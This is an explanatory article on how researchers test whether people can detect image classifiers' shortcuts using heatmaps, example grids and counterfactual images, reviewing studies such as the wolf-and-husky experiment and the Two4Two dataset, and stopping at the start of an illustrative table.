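# Can people detect a neural network's shortcuts from heatmaps, examples and counterfactual images?

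## What is a shortcut, and which explanations are supposed to reveal one?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. The standard example is an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into classes) that separates wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained one using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

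Most image classifiers today are neural networks (the wolf classifier was a simple formula on top of a network that Google had already trained). The network uses the pixel values to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, which a last step turns into a probability. With only two classes, a single logit is enough. A positive logit might mean wolf and a negative one husky, while a logit near zero means that the two classes get similar probabilities. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until the outputs agree with the labels on the training pictures. Nothing in that procedure favours the muzzle over the snow, since both are correlated with the label. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that when several cues are correlated with the label, networks tend to rely on whichever is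 easiest to fit.

The data can also contain a predictive pattern that the network never uses. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) therefore uses "spurious correlation" for the pattern in the data and "shortcut" only once a model relies on it. Some of these patterns come from the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than landbirds. Others come from how somebody collected the pictures, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A person who notices that all the wolves in the photographs stand in snow doesn't yet know whether the network relies on the snow.

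Ordinary testing doesn't expose a shortcut, because developers normally measure accuracy on pictures held back from their own data, which come from the same source and contain the same shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the positions varied, because it had learned position instead of shape. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original images, so no test on similar images can show which rule the network follows. The paper also describes a real network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learned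 to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

The classifier with the higher test accuracy can do worse on data from another source. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94.0% accuracy on held-back messages, helped by words such as "Posting", which occurs in the message headers. After they removed many such words from the training data, accuracy on the held-back messages fell to 88.6%, but accuracy on web pages about the two subjects rose from 57.3% to 69.0%.

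### The 2016 experiment with wolves and huskies

The usual advice is to ask for an explanation, which is a display of what the classifier's output depends on, so that a person can judge whether the reasons are good. Ribeiro and colleagues built the wolf classifier to test this with their own method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each altered version. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, which gives each patch a weight for its influence on the output. The viewer sees the patches with the largest weights and the rest of the picture in grey.

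The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labeled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next, they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

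Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. The 12 who named snow at the start had all speculated about other patterns too, and after the explanations the students were much more certain about snow.

The jump from 12 to 25 is large, and the explanations probably contributed to it. We can't tell how much, because everybody went through the two stages in the same order and nobody looked twice without explanations. Some people might have noticed the snow just from a second look at the ten pictures, two of which had revealing mistakes. Being asked the same question again could also have helped, since it suggests that the first answer was not good enough. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) later ran a larger husky and wolf experiment with separate groups.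 In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, they criticise another study with the same fixed order for this learning effect. They criticise the 2016 experiment for lacking a condition with an uninformative explanation. Such a condition matters because any highlighting may make people look harder.

The scoring also did not penalize students for naming cues that the classifier ignored, because the evaluators counted only mentions of snow. The experiment had no second classifier free of the shortcut, so it cannot show whether students who saw LIME's patches would have suspected a sound classifier of relying on the background too. The same doubts apply to the fall in trust. Without the patches, 12 of 27 people already suspected the snow from ten photographs and the classifier's predictions.

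Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, doubt the explanation itself. LIME hides a patch by filling it with the patch's average colour, and snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow. When they tested a standard network on a husky picture, it gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. Hiding all but one patch with average colours only lowered the probability to 77%, while hiding the same patches in black lowered it to 9%. LIME's weights therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of filler. This is less of a problem for the wolf classifier than it might seem, because a filler that resembles snow would make LIME understate the snow, and the 60 extra photographs established without LIME what the classifier relied on.

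### Heatmaps, examples, counterfactual images and concepts

LIME belongs to the largest family of explanation methods, feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. For images, the scores form a heatmap. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) contains a well-known example. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to understand questions but was following the faces of the people asking them. The example is a heatmap for a picture of a horse and rider, and it is brightest in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed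 from "car" to "horse". The classifier, an older type that was not a neural network, had excellent test accuracy.

The simplest heatmap for a neural network needs only one formula, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, put forward:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the logit of class $c$ for an image $I$, and $I_0$ is the image being explained. The derivative $w$ has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and the map shows the largest absolute value among each pixel's entries. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it alone would move the logit a lot.

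The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in one picture. It doesn't predict the effect of a large change, such as removing the snow altogether, or show whether a pixel's current value counts for or against the class. Raw gradient maps also tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse picture, instead divides the score among the pixels so that their shares add up to it. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works from one of the network's later layers and produces a coarser map.

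An example-based explanation consists of actual images. These may be similar cases, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or inputs sorted by the model's output. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) arranged 50 images in five columns by their logits, from very certain for one class, through unsure, to very certain for the other. For the wolf classifier, the column at the wolf end would be full of snow, and a husky or two among the wolves there would reveal the shortcut. The viewer has to do all the comparing, but sees the model's behaviour directly, filtered only by the choice of images.

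A counterfactual image is a version of an input altered so that the model's output changes. Suppose the input shows a husky on grass, and the altered version, which the classifier labels a wolf, shows the same dog on white ground. The difference between the two pictures suggests what the classifier responds to. People usually see the pair side by side. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), for instance, a person looks at both images and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data or discard it. Sixt and colleagues instead showed a row of images in which one image changes step by step as its logit moves from one class towards the other. Unlike a heatmap, such a row can show a change of colour or shape as well as a location.

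Concept-based explanations use a property represented inside the network, such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes how to find one. The analyst feeds the network photographs of striped things and random photographs, and records the activity in one layer. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the two sets of recordings, and the direction at right angles to that boundary represents "striped". The analyst can then measure how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction. *FastCAV* (2025), which computes these directions faster, finds, as expected, that "striped" influences "zebra" and that, among four colours, "red" matters most for "ladybug" and "fire engine".

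Other methods discover concepts automatically and leave the viewer to name them. They show either a row of images with the relevant region of each highlighted or a set of small patches cut from different photographs. If every patch from the wolf classifier showed snow, the viewer could tell that it was relying on snow. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gave participants ten such patches for each concept and asked them to mark the concepts that had nothing to do with the object. The instructions began with the story of the wolves and the snow, which told participants in advance what sort of thing to expect.

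### Explanations against plain inspection

A person can also study what a classifier relies on without any of these methods, by looking at pictures and the classifier's predictions for them. Explanations take effort to produce and read, and they can mislead, so the question is whether they help people find shortcuts better than looking at inputs and predictions does. Sixt and colleagues asked nearly the same question and tested it with artificial images called Two4Two. They suspected that in practice people often find biases just by inspecting inputs and predictions, and gave Twitter as an example.

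Twitter used a model to crop posted photographs, centring each preview on the point where a viewer would probably look first. In September 2020 users noticed from the previews of pictures they had posted that the model seemed to prefer white faces. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) describes a photo of a Zoom call in which the crop kept the white user and cut out his Black colleague, and a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell whose preview showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the model before launch and found no bias. According to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the test ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, and each trial put two faces into one image.

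Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the earlier test for the company with 10,000 trials per comparison. Twitter's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), reports a difference of 4 percentage points from an even split in favour of white people over Black people, and of 8 points in favour of women over men. The sampling error with 200 trials is about 3.5 points, so the earlier test could easily have missed the racial difference.

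The users were right about the pattern in the model's outputs, but they did not identify the cue behind it. One user ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background, and in those trials the model favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responds to contrast, because most of the photographs in their own tests had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. They call the evidence for this speculative, and their study did not establish the cause.

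## How do experimenters know what the network really relies on?

Nobody could check the Twitter users' guesses, because nobody knew which cue the cropping model was using. To test whether explanations help people find shortcuts, researchers need a network whose cues they already know. They can add a shortcut to the training pictures, but the network may never use it.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two pictures, one per class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either the central object or the edge object was enough to tell the classes apart, and the network classified both pictures correctly. The researchers then tested it on pictures that contained only the central object or only the edge object. It got every edge picture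 right but did no better than guessing on the central ones. An answer key written from the dataset alone would have wrongly listed the central object as a cue the network relied on.

Two pictures show that this can happen, but they are too few to measure how often it does. Many models of the same type can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman had earlier called the Rashomon effect. Sixt and colleagues add that a cue's importance depends on the network's architecture, the training procedure and even the random weights from which training starts. Two networks trained on the same pictures might therefore rely on different cues, so the only safe course is to train the network first and then measure what it relies on.

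### The Two4Two animals

Reliance is easiest to measure when researchers can change one thing in a picture and leave everything else alone. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents a program for this purpose. It draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, from a short list of numbers.

Each animal consists of eight blocks. Four form a straight spine, and two at each end form a pair of legs. One pair always points outwards, while the other can slide parallel to the spine. The sliding pair's position is a number from 0 (fully inwards, a clear Peeky) to 1 (fully outwards, a clear Stretchy). At 0.5 the sliding legs are level with the last block of the spine. The two animals are identical at this position, according to the documentation of an early version, *two4two Image Dataset Generator*.

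The other numbers control the animal's colour and the background colour (both from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), the bend of the spine, three angles of rotation and the animal's place in the frame. Colour, block shape and leg position occupy the same pixels. The designers wanted this spatial overlap because a heatmap can only mark a place.

In their 2022 study, Sixt and colleagues gave Peekies leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies leg positions from 0.48 upwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely, so the legs don't help to tell them apart, and using other features can improve the network's accuracy. If the positions are spread evenly over each animal's range, about 7.7% of the pictures fall in this overlap, and a network that used only the legs, and read them perfectly, would be right about 96.2% of the time. The trained network was right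 on 96.7% of the test pictures. The two figures are much too close to show whether it used anything besides the legs.

The researchers then tied two more attributes to the class, in different ways. Inside the ambiguous zone, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Outside it this preference gradually faded until both animals came in all colours equally. Block shape worked the other way round. Animals that were clearly Peekies (legs below 0.45) had mostly cubic blocks and animals that were clearly Stretchies (legs above 0.55) had mostly round ones, but between 0.45 and 0.55 all shapes were equally common. In terms of probabilities,

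$$P(\text{class} \mid \text{legs}, \text{shape}) = P(\text{class} \mid \text{legs})$$

for every leg position, while inside the ambiguous zone

$$P(\text{class} \mid \text{legs}, \text{colour}) \neq P(\text{class} \mid \text{legs}).$$

Shape predicts the class quite well on its own, but it adds nothing for a network that reads the legs perfectly. Colour is a poor guide on its own because it is unrelated to the class in most pictures, but it helps in exactly the cases where the legs fail. Colour is also harder to notice by eye because it is more evenly distributed than shape. The remaining attributes (background, rotation, bending and position) had no connection with the class.

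### Changing one attribute at a time

To find out what the trained network had picked up, Sixt and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute. Since the program draws both from the same numbers apart from one, any difference in the logit must come from that attribute. Write $\Delta a$ for the change in the attribute and $\Delta f$ for the resulting change in the logit. The researchers computed three measures over many such pairs:

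- the percentage of pairs in which the logit changes sign, so that the prediction flips from one animal to the other;
- the median of $|\Delta f|$, which is the typical size of the effect regardless of its direction;
- the coefficient of determination $R^2$ of a straight line fitted to the changes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta f_i - \alpha - \beta\,\Delta a_i)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta f_i - \overline{\Delta f})^2}$$

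Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the intercept and slope of the fitted line, and $\overline{\Delta f}$ is the average change in the logit. $R^2$ is close to 1 if the line accurately predicts the size and direction of the logit's change from the attribute's change, and close to 0 if it predicts little better than the average change does.

| Attribute | Tied to the class in the data? | Predictions flipped | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
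|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | Yes | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | Yes | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Vertical position | No | 2.96% | 0.597 | 0.007 |
| Background colour | No | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (yaw) | No | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Rotation (roll) | No | 2.26% | 0.413 | 0.001 |
| Bending | No | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
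| Rotation (pitch) | No | 3.50% | 0.627 | 0.000 |
| Horizontal position | No | 3.38% | 0.581 | 0.000 |

The legs come first on every measure and colour comes second. Changing the legs couldn't flip close to 100% of the predictions, because many changes of leg position leave the animal in the same class. Changing the block shape flips 3.92% of the predictions, only slightly more than the 3.64% flipped by bending the animal, which has nothing to do with its class. On median logit change, shape ranks eighth out of ten, behind bending, both position attributes and two of the three rotations. These two measures alone give no good reason to call shape a cue and bending irrelevant.

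Only $R^2$ distinguishes block shape (0.307) from spine bending (0.000). Making the blocks rounder tends to push the logit in the same direction from one picture to the next. Bending the spine moves it about as far, but towards Peeky in some pictures and towards Stretchy in others. Sixt and colleagues also examined the internal features from which the network computes its logit. Bending changes those features slightly more than shape does (an average distance of 68.9 against 66.9). But the average angle between the change and the direction that raises the logit is 89.8 degrees for bending and 88.5 for shape, and a change at 90 degrees has no effect on the logit. So the network does rely on shape, but only slightly.

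Shape adds no information once the legs are known, but the network probably uses it because no network detects the legs perfectly. When the animal's pose makes the legs hard to see, round blocks are still decent evidence for a Stretchy.

$R^2$ doesn't measure the size of an effect, so an attribute with a tiny but perfectly linear effect would score 1. It also only detects effects that follow a straight line. The bend runs from 18 degrees one way to 18 degrees the other. If bending in either direction moved the network's output towards Stretchy, the two halves would cancel and $R^2$ would be about zero, even though the network was using the bend systematically. Yaw, which turns the animal through a full circle, has a similar problem, because a straight line treats 1 degree and 359 degrees as far apart although the pictures are nearly the same.

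An $R^2$ of zero therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores bending. The claim is believable because the dataset was designed so that bending was independent of the class, and training therefore didn't reward the network for connecting the two. A more mundane explanation for the 3.64% is that bending and turning the animal change how clearly its legs show. Plotting the average logit against the bend would be a better check than fitting a straight line, and would take very little work.

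### What should count as relevant?

Sixt and colleagues fixed their answer key before collecting participants' answers. Leg position, colour and block shape were relevant, while background, rotation and bending were irrelevant. Rotation and bending shared one question. An attribute counts as relevant in this key if changing it pushes the prediction in a consistent direction, but other reasonable definitions of relevance give different keys.

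*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes the search for spurious features as testing whether something the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects its output. By that definition every attribute in the table is relevant, because even the background flips 2.64% of the predictions. If a scanner's background shade changes one patient's diagnosis, that matters to the patient even if the same shade pushes other diagnoses the opposite way. A stricter definition would count only attributes that add information about the class, which would include leg position and colour but exclude block shape.

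The published key marks participants wrong if they call the background relevant, although the broad definition would make them right. This affects the scores, because some participants who saw counterfactual images noticed faint background changes and called the background relevant. For finding shortcuts, though, the consistent-direction definition seems the best of the three. Someone looking for a shortcut wants to know which cue the network treats as a sign of which class. An attribute that changes the output in no consistent direction is a different fault and needs a different remedy. Under the strict definition, shape would not count as relevant if the network could have done without it, even when the network does use it.

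An answer key for one network also doesn't carry over to another. In the 2021 Two4Two study, rotation was a planted cue and block shape was not, so the right answers for those two attributes were the reverse of the later ones. Schuessler and colleagues based that key on how they had built the dataset and reported no measurement of the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore list them among the researchers who assume the network learned what its designers intended.

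### Planting a shortcut in real photographs

Researchers can add a signal to photographs, which don't come with a list of numbers to change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. Their contamination function takes a picture, its label and a chosen signal, and adds the signal if the picture has a particular label. For the hand X-rays, where the network estimates the patient's stage of development, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto every pre-puberty image and no others. The other two signals were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

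After training, they checked whether the network had taken the bait. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for a picture $x$ without the signal, let $x^{+c}$ be the same picture with signal $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that went with the signal in training. The spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Suppose the network assigns 1,000 hand X-rays without a tag to classes other than pre-puberty. If experimenters paste the tag onto all of them and the network then assigns 900 to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. The condition $f(x) \neq j$ excludes pictures that the network already puts in the pre-puberty class, because experimenters couldn't tell from them whether the tag would have put them there.

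Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They trained five networks of each kind from different random starting weights and averaged the results, which guards against drawing conclusions from one unusual network.

The thresholds are far apart, and the experiments include no networks that score between them. In the spurious networks, the shortcut overrides almost everything else in the picture. Shortcuts in practice may be much weaker. Changing the colour flips about 7% of the Two4Two network's predictions. This percentage is not a spurious score, since it averages over colour changes of all sizes and in both directions, but a network with so mild a preference would surely score far below 0.85. Detecting the hospital tag is therefore a very different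 test from detecting the colour of a Stretchy, though both shortcuts were planted.

A high score shows that the tag is enough to produce the answer "pre-puberty", but the network may still use the bones as well. This distinction was a problem for an earlier experiment by the same group. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. They then tested it on empty skies and empty forests. It labelled 97% of them with the animal that had been paired with that background, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. From this they concluded that an ideal heatmap would mark only the background.

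Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same pictures and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. The backgrounds were enough to classify the pictures, but the network had learned the animals as well. A heatmap with some of its weight on the dog could therefore be correct and still score lower, because only the background counts as right in the answer key. In addition, a bamboo forest with a dog-shaped hole in it still shows the shape of a dog, so even a heatmap confined to the background might mean that the network was relying on the dog's outline.

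The researchers address this by making every other cue useless. Before adding the artefact, they keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and otherwise switch it to the other class. A network that ignores the artefact will then be right at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time on average, so any accuracy reliably above that must come from the artefact. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are independent of the original ones. The researchers trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, with artefacts such as a watermark or a stripe of noise in one class. Seventy per cent scored above 95% on test pictures, which they could only have done by relying almost entirely on the artefact.

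This method shows what the network relies on much more reliably than a test on empty backgrounds, but a classifier trained on coin tosses doesn't learn to identify birds. A participant who knows birds would soon notice that its labels make no sense. Zhou and colleagues tested heatmaps by computer, so the meaningless labels didn't matter. They also noticed that a network can treat a missing artefact as evidence. If only one class has a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is evidence for the other class, and a heatmap that highlights it is correct. They therefore count every place where an artefact could have appeared as part of the correct answer.

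Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common of those colours. Because they built the network this way, they know exactly what it relies on. But the shortcuts people worry about come from training, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an evaluation based only on hand-built networks might be biased.

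### Pasted objects, and the price of each method

Some experimenters establish only that one network relies on a feature more than another does. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made BAM, a dataset of 100,000 pictures, by cutting ten kinds of objects out of photographs and pasting them at random places into ten kinds of scenes. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey instead, the results were reversed. These tests show that objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, but not how much a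 given object matters to either, and Yang and Kim claim only the comparison.

They also turned the pasted object into a shortcut. They trained ten scene networks, the first with a dog added to every picture of one scene class (bamboo forest), the second with a dog in two classes, and so on up to all ten. When they removed the dog from the bamboo forests, accuracy on that class fell from 97% to 78% for the network trained with the dog in one class. It still fell from 95% to 81% with the dog in six classes, although a dog is by then weak evidence for any one of them. With seven or more classes, it never fell by more than two points. The effect therefore shrank fairly abruptly between six and seven classes, rather than gradually as the design of the dataset suggests. These figures are for a single scene class, so chance may have made the change look more abrupt.

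BAM's pictures are less suitable for experiments with people. Sixt and colleagues object that they look artificial, that participants would quickly suspect the background, and that it would be difficult to add a second bias. Schuessler and colleagues similarly argue that photographs have the advantage of looking natural, unlike a picture of a dog floating in a bamboo forest. The dogs in the bird and dog experiment also look unnatural.

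Two4Two doesn't use photographs, so its users can plant several cues at once, have them share the same pixels, and measure each one separately. Participants also have no prior opinions about how to recognise a Peeky. Schuessler and colleagues count this as an advantage because participants in an earlier study with real photographs had reasoned from their knowledge of riding equipment. Excluding such knowledge makes the experiment cleaner, but people who check real classifiers depend on it. The students in the wolf experiment could see that snow was a bad reason because they knew what a wolf was. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does poorly on Two4Two would probably also do poorly on photographs with overlapping attributes. That is plausible, but a method that works on eight blocks could still fail on a street scene.

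Planted tags and stripes keep the real X-rays and the real medical task, but the shortcut has to be something a short program can add to a finished picture. A tag sits in its own corner, where a heatmap can easily point to it. No such program can turn a dog's head or lengthen its fur, so the experiments leave out shortcuts that are part of the object itself. Image-editing networks may close some of this gap. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) uses them to change one property of a real picture step by step while recording the classifier's response, which is close to what Two4Two does with its numbers. But an editing network has learned its own associations from photographs. If it darkens a husky's fur and also dulls the snow a little, the change in the logit could come from either.

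## What should participants be asked, and what should the answers be compared with?

Once researchers know which cues a network uses, they have to find out whether participants know them too. They have mainly used four tasks, in which participants mark attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model, say whether they would recommend it for real use, predict its output on new inputs, or choose the fairer of two models. People can do well on some of these tasks without finding a shortcut, and badly on others even after finding one.

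### Four tasks

Sixt and colleagues used the most direct task. They asked how relevant each of five attributes of the Two4Two animals was "for the system". Participants answered "relevant" or "irrelevant", justified the answer in a full sentence and earned £0.40 for each correct one. Each answer concerns one attribute, so the researchers could compare it with the system's measured reliance on that attribute. The weakness is that participants are given the list of candidates, so even someone who would never have thought of block shape is prompted to consider it, whereas the students in the wolf experiment had to think of the snow themselves. A correct "relevant" also doesn't show that the participant knows which colour goes with which animal.

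Recommending a model for deployment is closer to a decision people face at work. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants gave a rating from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely") and a reason. A low rating might mean the person found a shortcut, but it might also come from high standards or a general distrust of AI. People may also give a high rating despite finding a shortcut. When Sixt and colleagues piloted this task, participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

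That may not have been a mistake, since a biased model can still be right nearly all the time. People also disagree about how much a bias matters. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, ran experiments with more than 1,500 participants and found that women trusted the fairer model more often than men did. Participants also gave fairness more weight when they read about it in text than when they saw it in a bar chart. So two people who notice the same bias can give different ratings.

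Ratings carry some information about what people have noticed. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that comprehension and trust were inversely related when people looked at visualisations of a biased loan model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), the two groups that received the most explanatory material had the largest share of people who called an unfair model fair and the smallest share who correctly identified what was unfair about it. The researchers could see this only because they asked about the unfairness separately.

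In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output. In each of three rounds, Colin and colleagues had participants study five images with the classifier's predictions and then predict its output on seven new ones. Their Utility score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations. Participants who had heatmaps during training didn't see any during the test, because a heatmap can reveal the prediction. If a method always highlighted the left side for "wolf" and the right side for "husky", people who saw its heatmaps during the test could predict perfectly without learning anything about what the classifier uses.

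González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object that hiding the explanations during the test makes the task too hard to learn from a few examples and makes the test unlike the training. Their models answered questions by picking words from a passage, and participants still saw ten highlighted words during the test. But those words often included the model's answer, so participants could do quite well by choosing among them. Hiding the explanation seems better for testing whether people can find shortcuts, because what matters is what they have learned about the classifier.

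Forward simulation has a worse problem with weak shortcuts. A person who read the legs of the Two4Two animals perfectly and ignored everything else would be right 96.2% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the network. With two classes, the person and the network disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they would agree on at least 92.9% of the pictures. The person would seem to understand the network very well without having noticed that it uses colour.

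*NoMatterXAI* (2024) asked participants to choose the less biased of two classifiers of online comments. The study used three classifiers, with measured gender biases of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%. Before choosing, participants read how often each classifier's decisions stayed the same after a program had swapped gender words such as "she" and "he". The researchers excluded 29 of 149 workers for answering within ten seconds or failing an attention check. The rest did better than chance on all three pairs. However, the researchers had already picked gender as the cue and reduced the explanation to one percentage, so participants did not have to discover the cue themselves. The evidence that participants did better than chance was also weakest for the pair with the largest difference in bias and strongest for the pair with the smallest, which is odd if people were responding to the size of the bias.

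When participants choose between two models, their accuracy also depends heavily on which two they are shown. González and colleagues asked people which of two question-answering models would work better in practice. With a good model and a very bad one, people chose correctly 89% of the time using simple gradient highlighting and 95% using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. With a mediocre model in place of the very bad one, the figures were 85% and 52%, so the large difference between the methods appeared only with the harder pair. Even a correct choice shows only that one model is better than the other, and both may rely on the same shortcut. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) automated the selection and found that explanations did worse than a baseline at picking the fairest model, although they could still reveal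 biased predictions within a single model.

### What to compare the answers with

A group that sees explanations needs a comparison group that doesn't. The comparison group normally still sees images and the model's predictions, as in Colin and colleagues' baseline condition. People can learn a lot from these alone, and the experiment should measure only what the explanation adds.

Sixt and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, a grid of 50 images sorted by logit. Every condition had ten rows of five images, so all groups saw the same number of images, but not the same information. The sorted grid showed 50 different animals, which gave participants more variety, while the counterfactual grid showed ten animals in five versions each, which made comparisons cleaner. The researchers also ran a preliminary study with 50 people to check that at least one planted cue was hard to find with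 the sorted grid, because if every cue had been easy to find, no explanation could have done better.

Colin and colleagues included an uninformative heatmap, which the wolf experiment lacked. It shows the places that naturally catch the eye, and a program computes it from the picture without using the classifier. If people do as well with this map as with the real heatmap, the real one has probably helped by making them pay attention.

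In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment on a different task, in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. LIME's highlighting raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% CI 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95% CI 3 to 10). The two intervals overlap. Without the random-highlighting control, the whole 10 points would have looked like a benefit of LIME.

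Experiments also need a control network without a shortcut. If every network has one, a participant who always suspects a shortcut gets a perfect score. Two4Two partly addresses this by including attributes that the network ignores. A separate clean network also tests whether people mistake a correct explanation for evidence of a shortcut. A wolf standing in snow is surrounded by it, so a blurry heatmap will spill onto the snow even if the network uses only the animal. Researchers can measure how often this misleads people by showing the same photographs with a clean network and with one that uses the snow.

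### Scoring hits and false alarms

Sixt and colleagues mainly measured the percentage of correct answers. Three of their five attributes were relevant and two were irrelevant, so a participant who always answered "relevant" would score 60% and one who always answered "irrelevant" would score 40%. At £0.40 per correct answer, the first would earn £1.20 and the second £0.80, even though both had learned equally little. An explanation that only made people more suspicious, and so more likely to answer "relevant", would therefore raise their scores.

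To separate suspicion from knowledge, researchers can count the two kinds of attribute separately. The hit rate $H$ is the share of used cues that people call relevant, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of ignored cues that they call relevant:

$$H = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{answers about used cues}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{answers about ignored cues}}$$

Signal-detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, turns these rates into two further measures. It assumes that each cue gives a person some amount of evidence, and that the person says "relevant" when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies, but on average it is stronger for cues that the network uses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

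$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Sensitivity, $d'$ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for used cues and for ignored cues, in units of the evidence's spread. It is zero for someone who can't tell used cues from ignored ones. The response criterion $c$ is how far the person's threshold for saying "relevant" is above the midpoint between those averages, so it is positive for someone reluctant to say "relevant" and negative for someone who says it readily.

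Suppose that 100 people see heatmaps, another 100 see a sorted grid, and everyone judges three used cues and two ignored ones. These figures are invented:

| | Heatmap group | Grid group |
|---|---|---|
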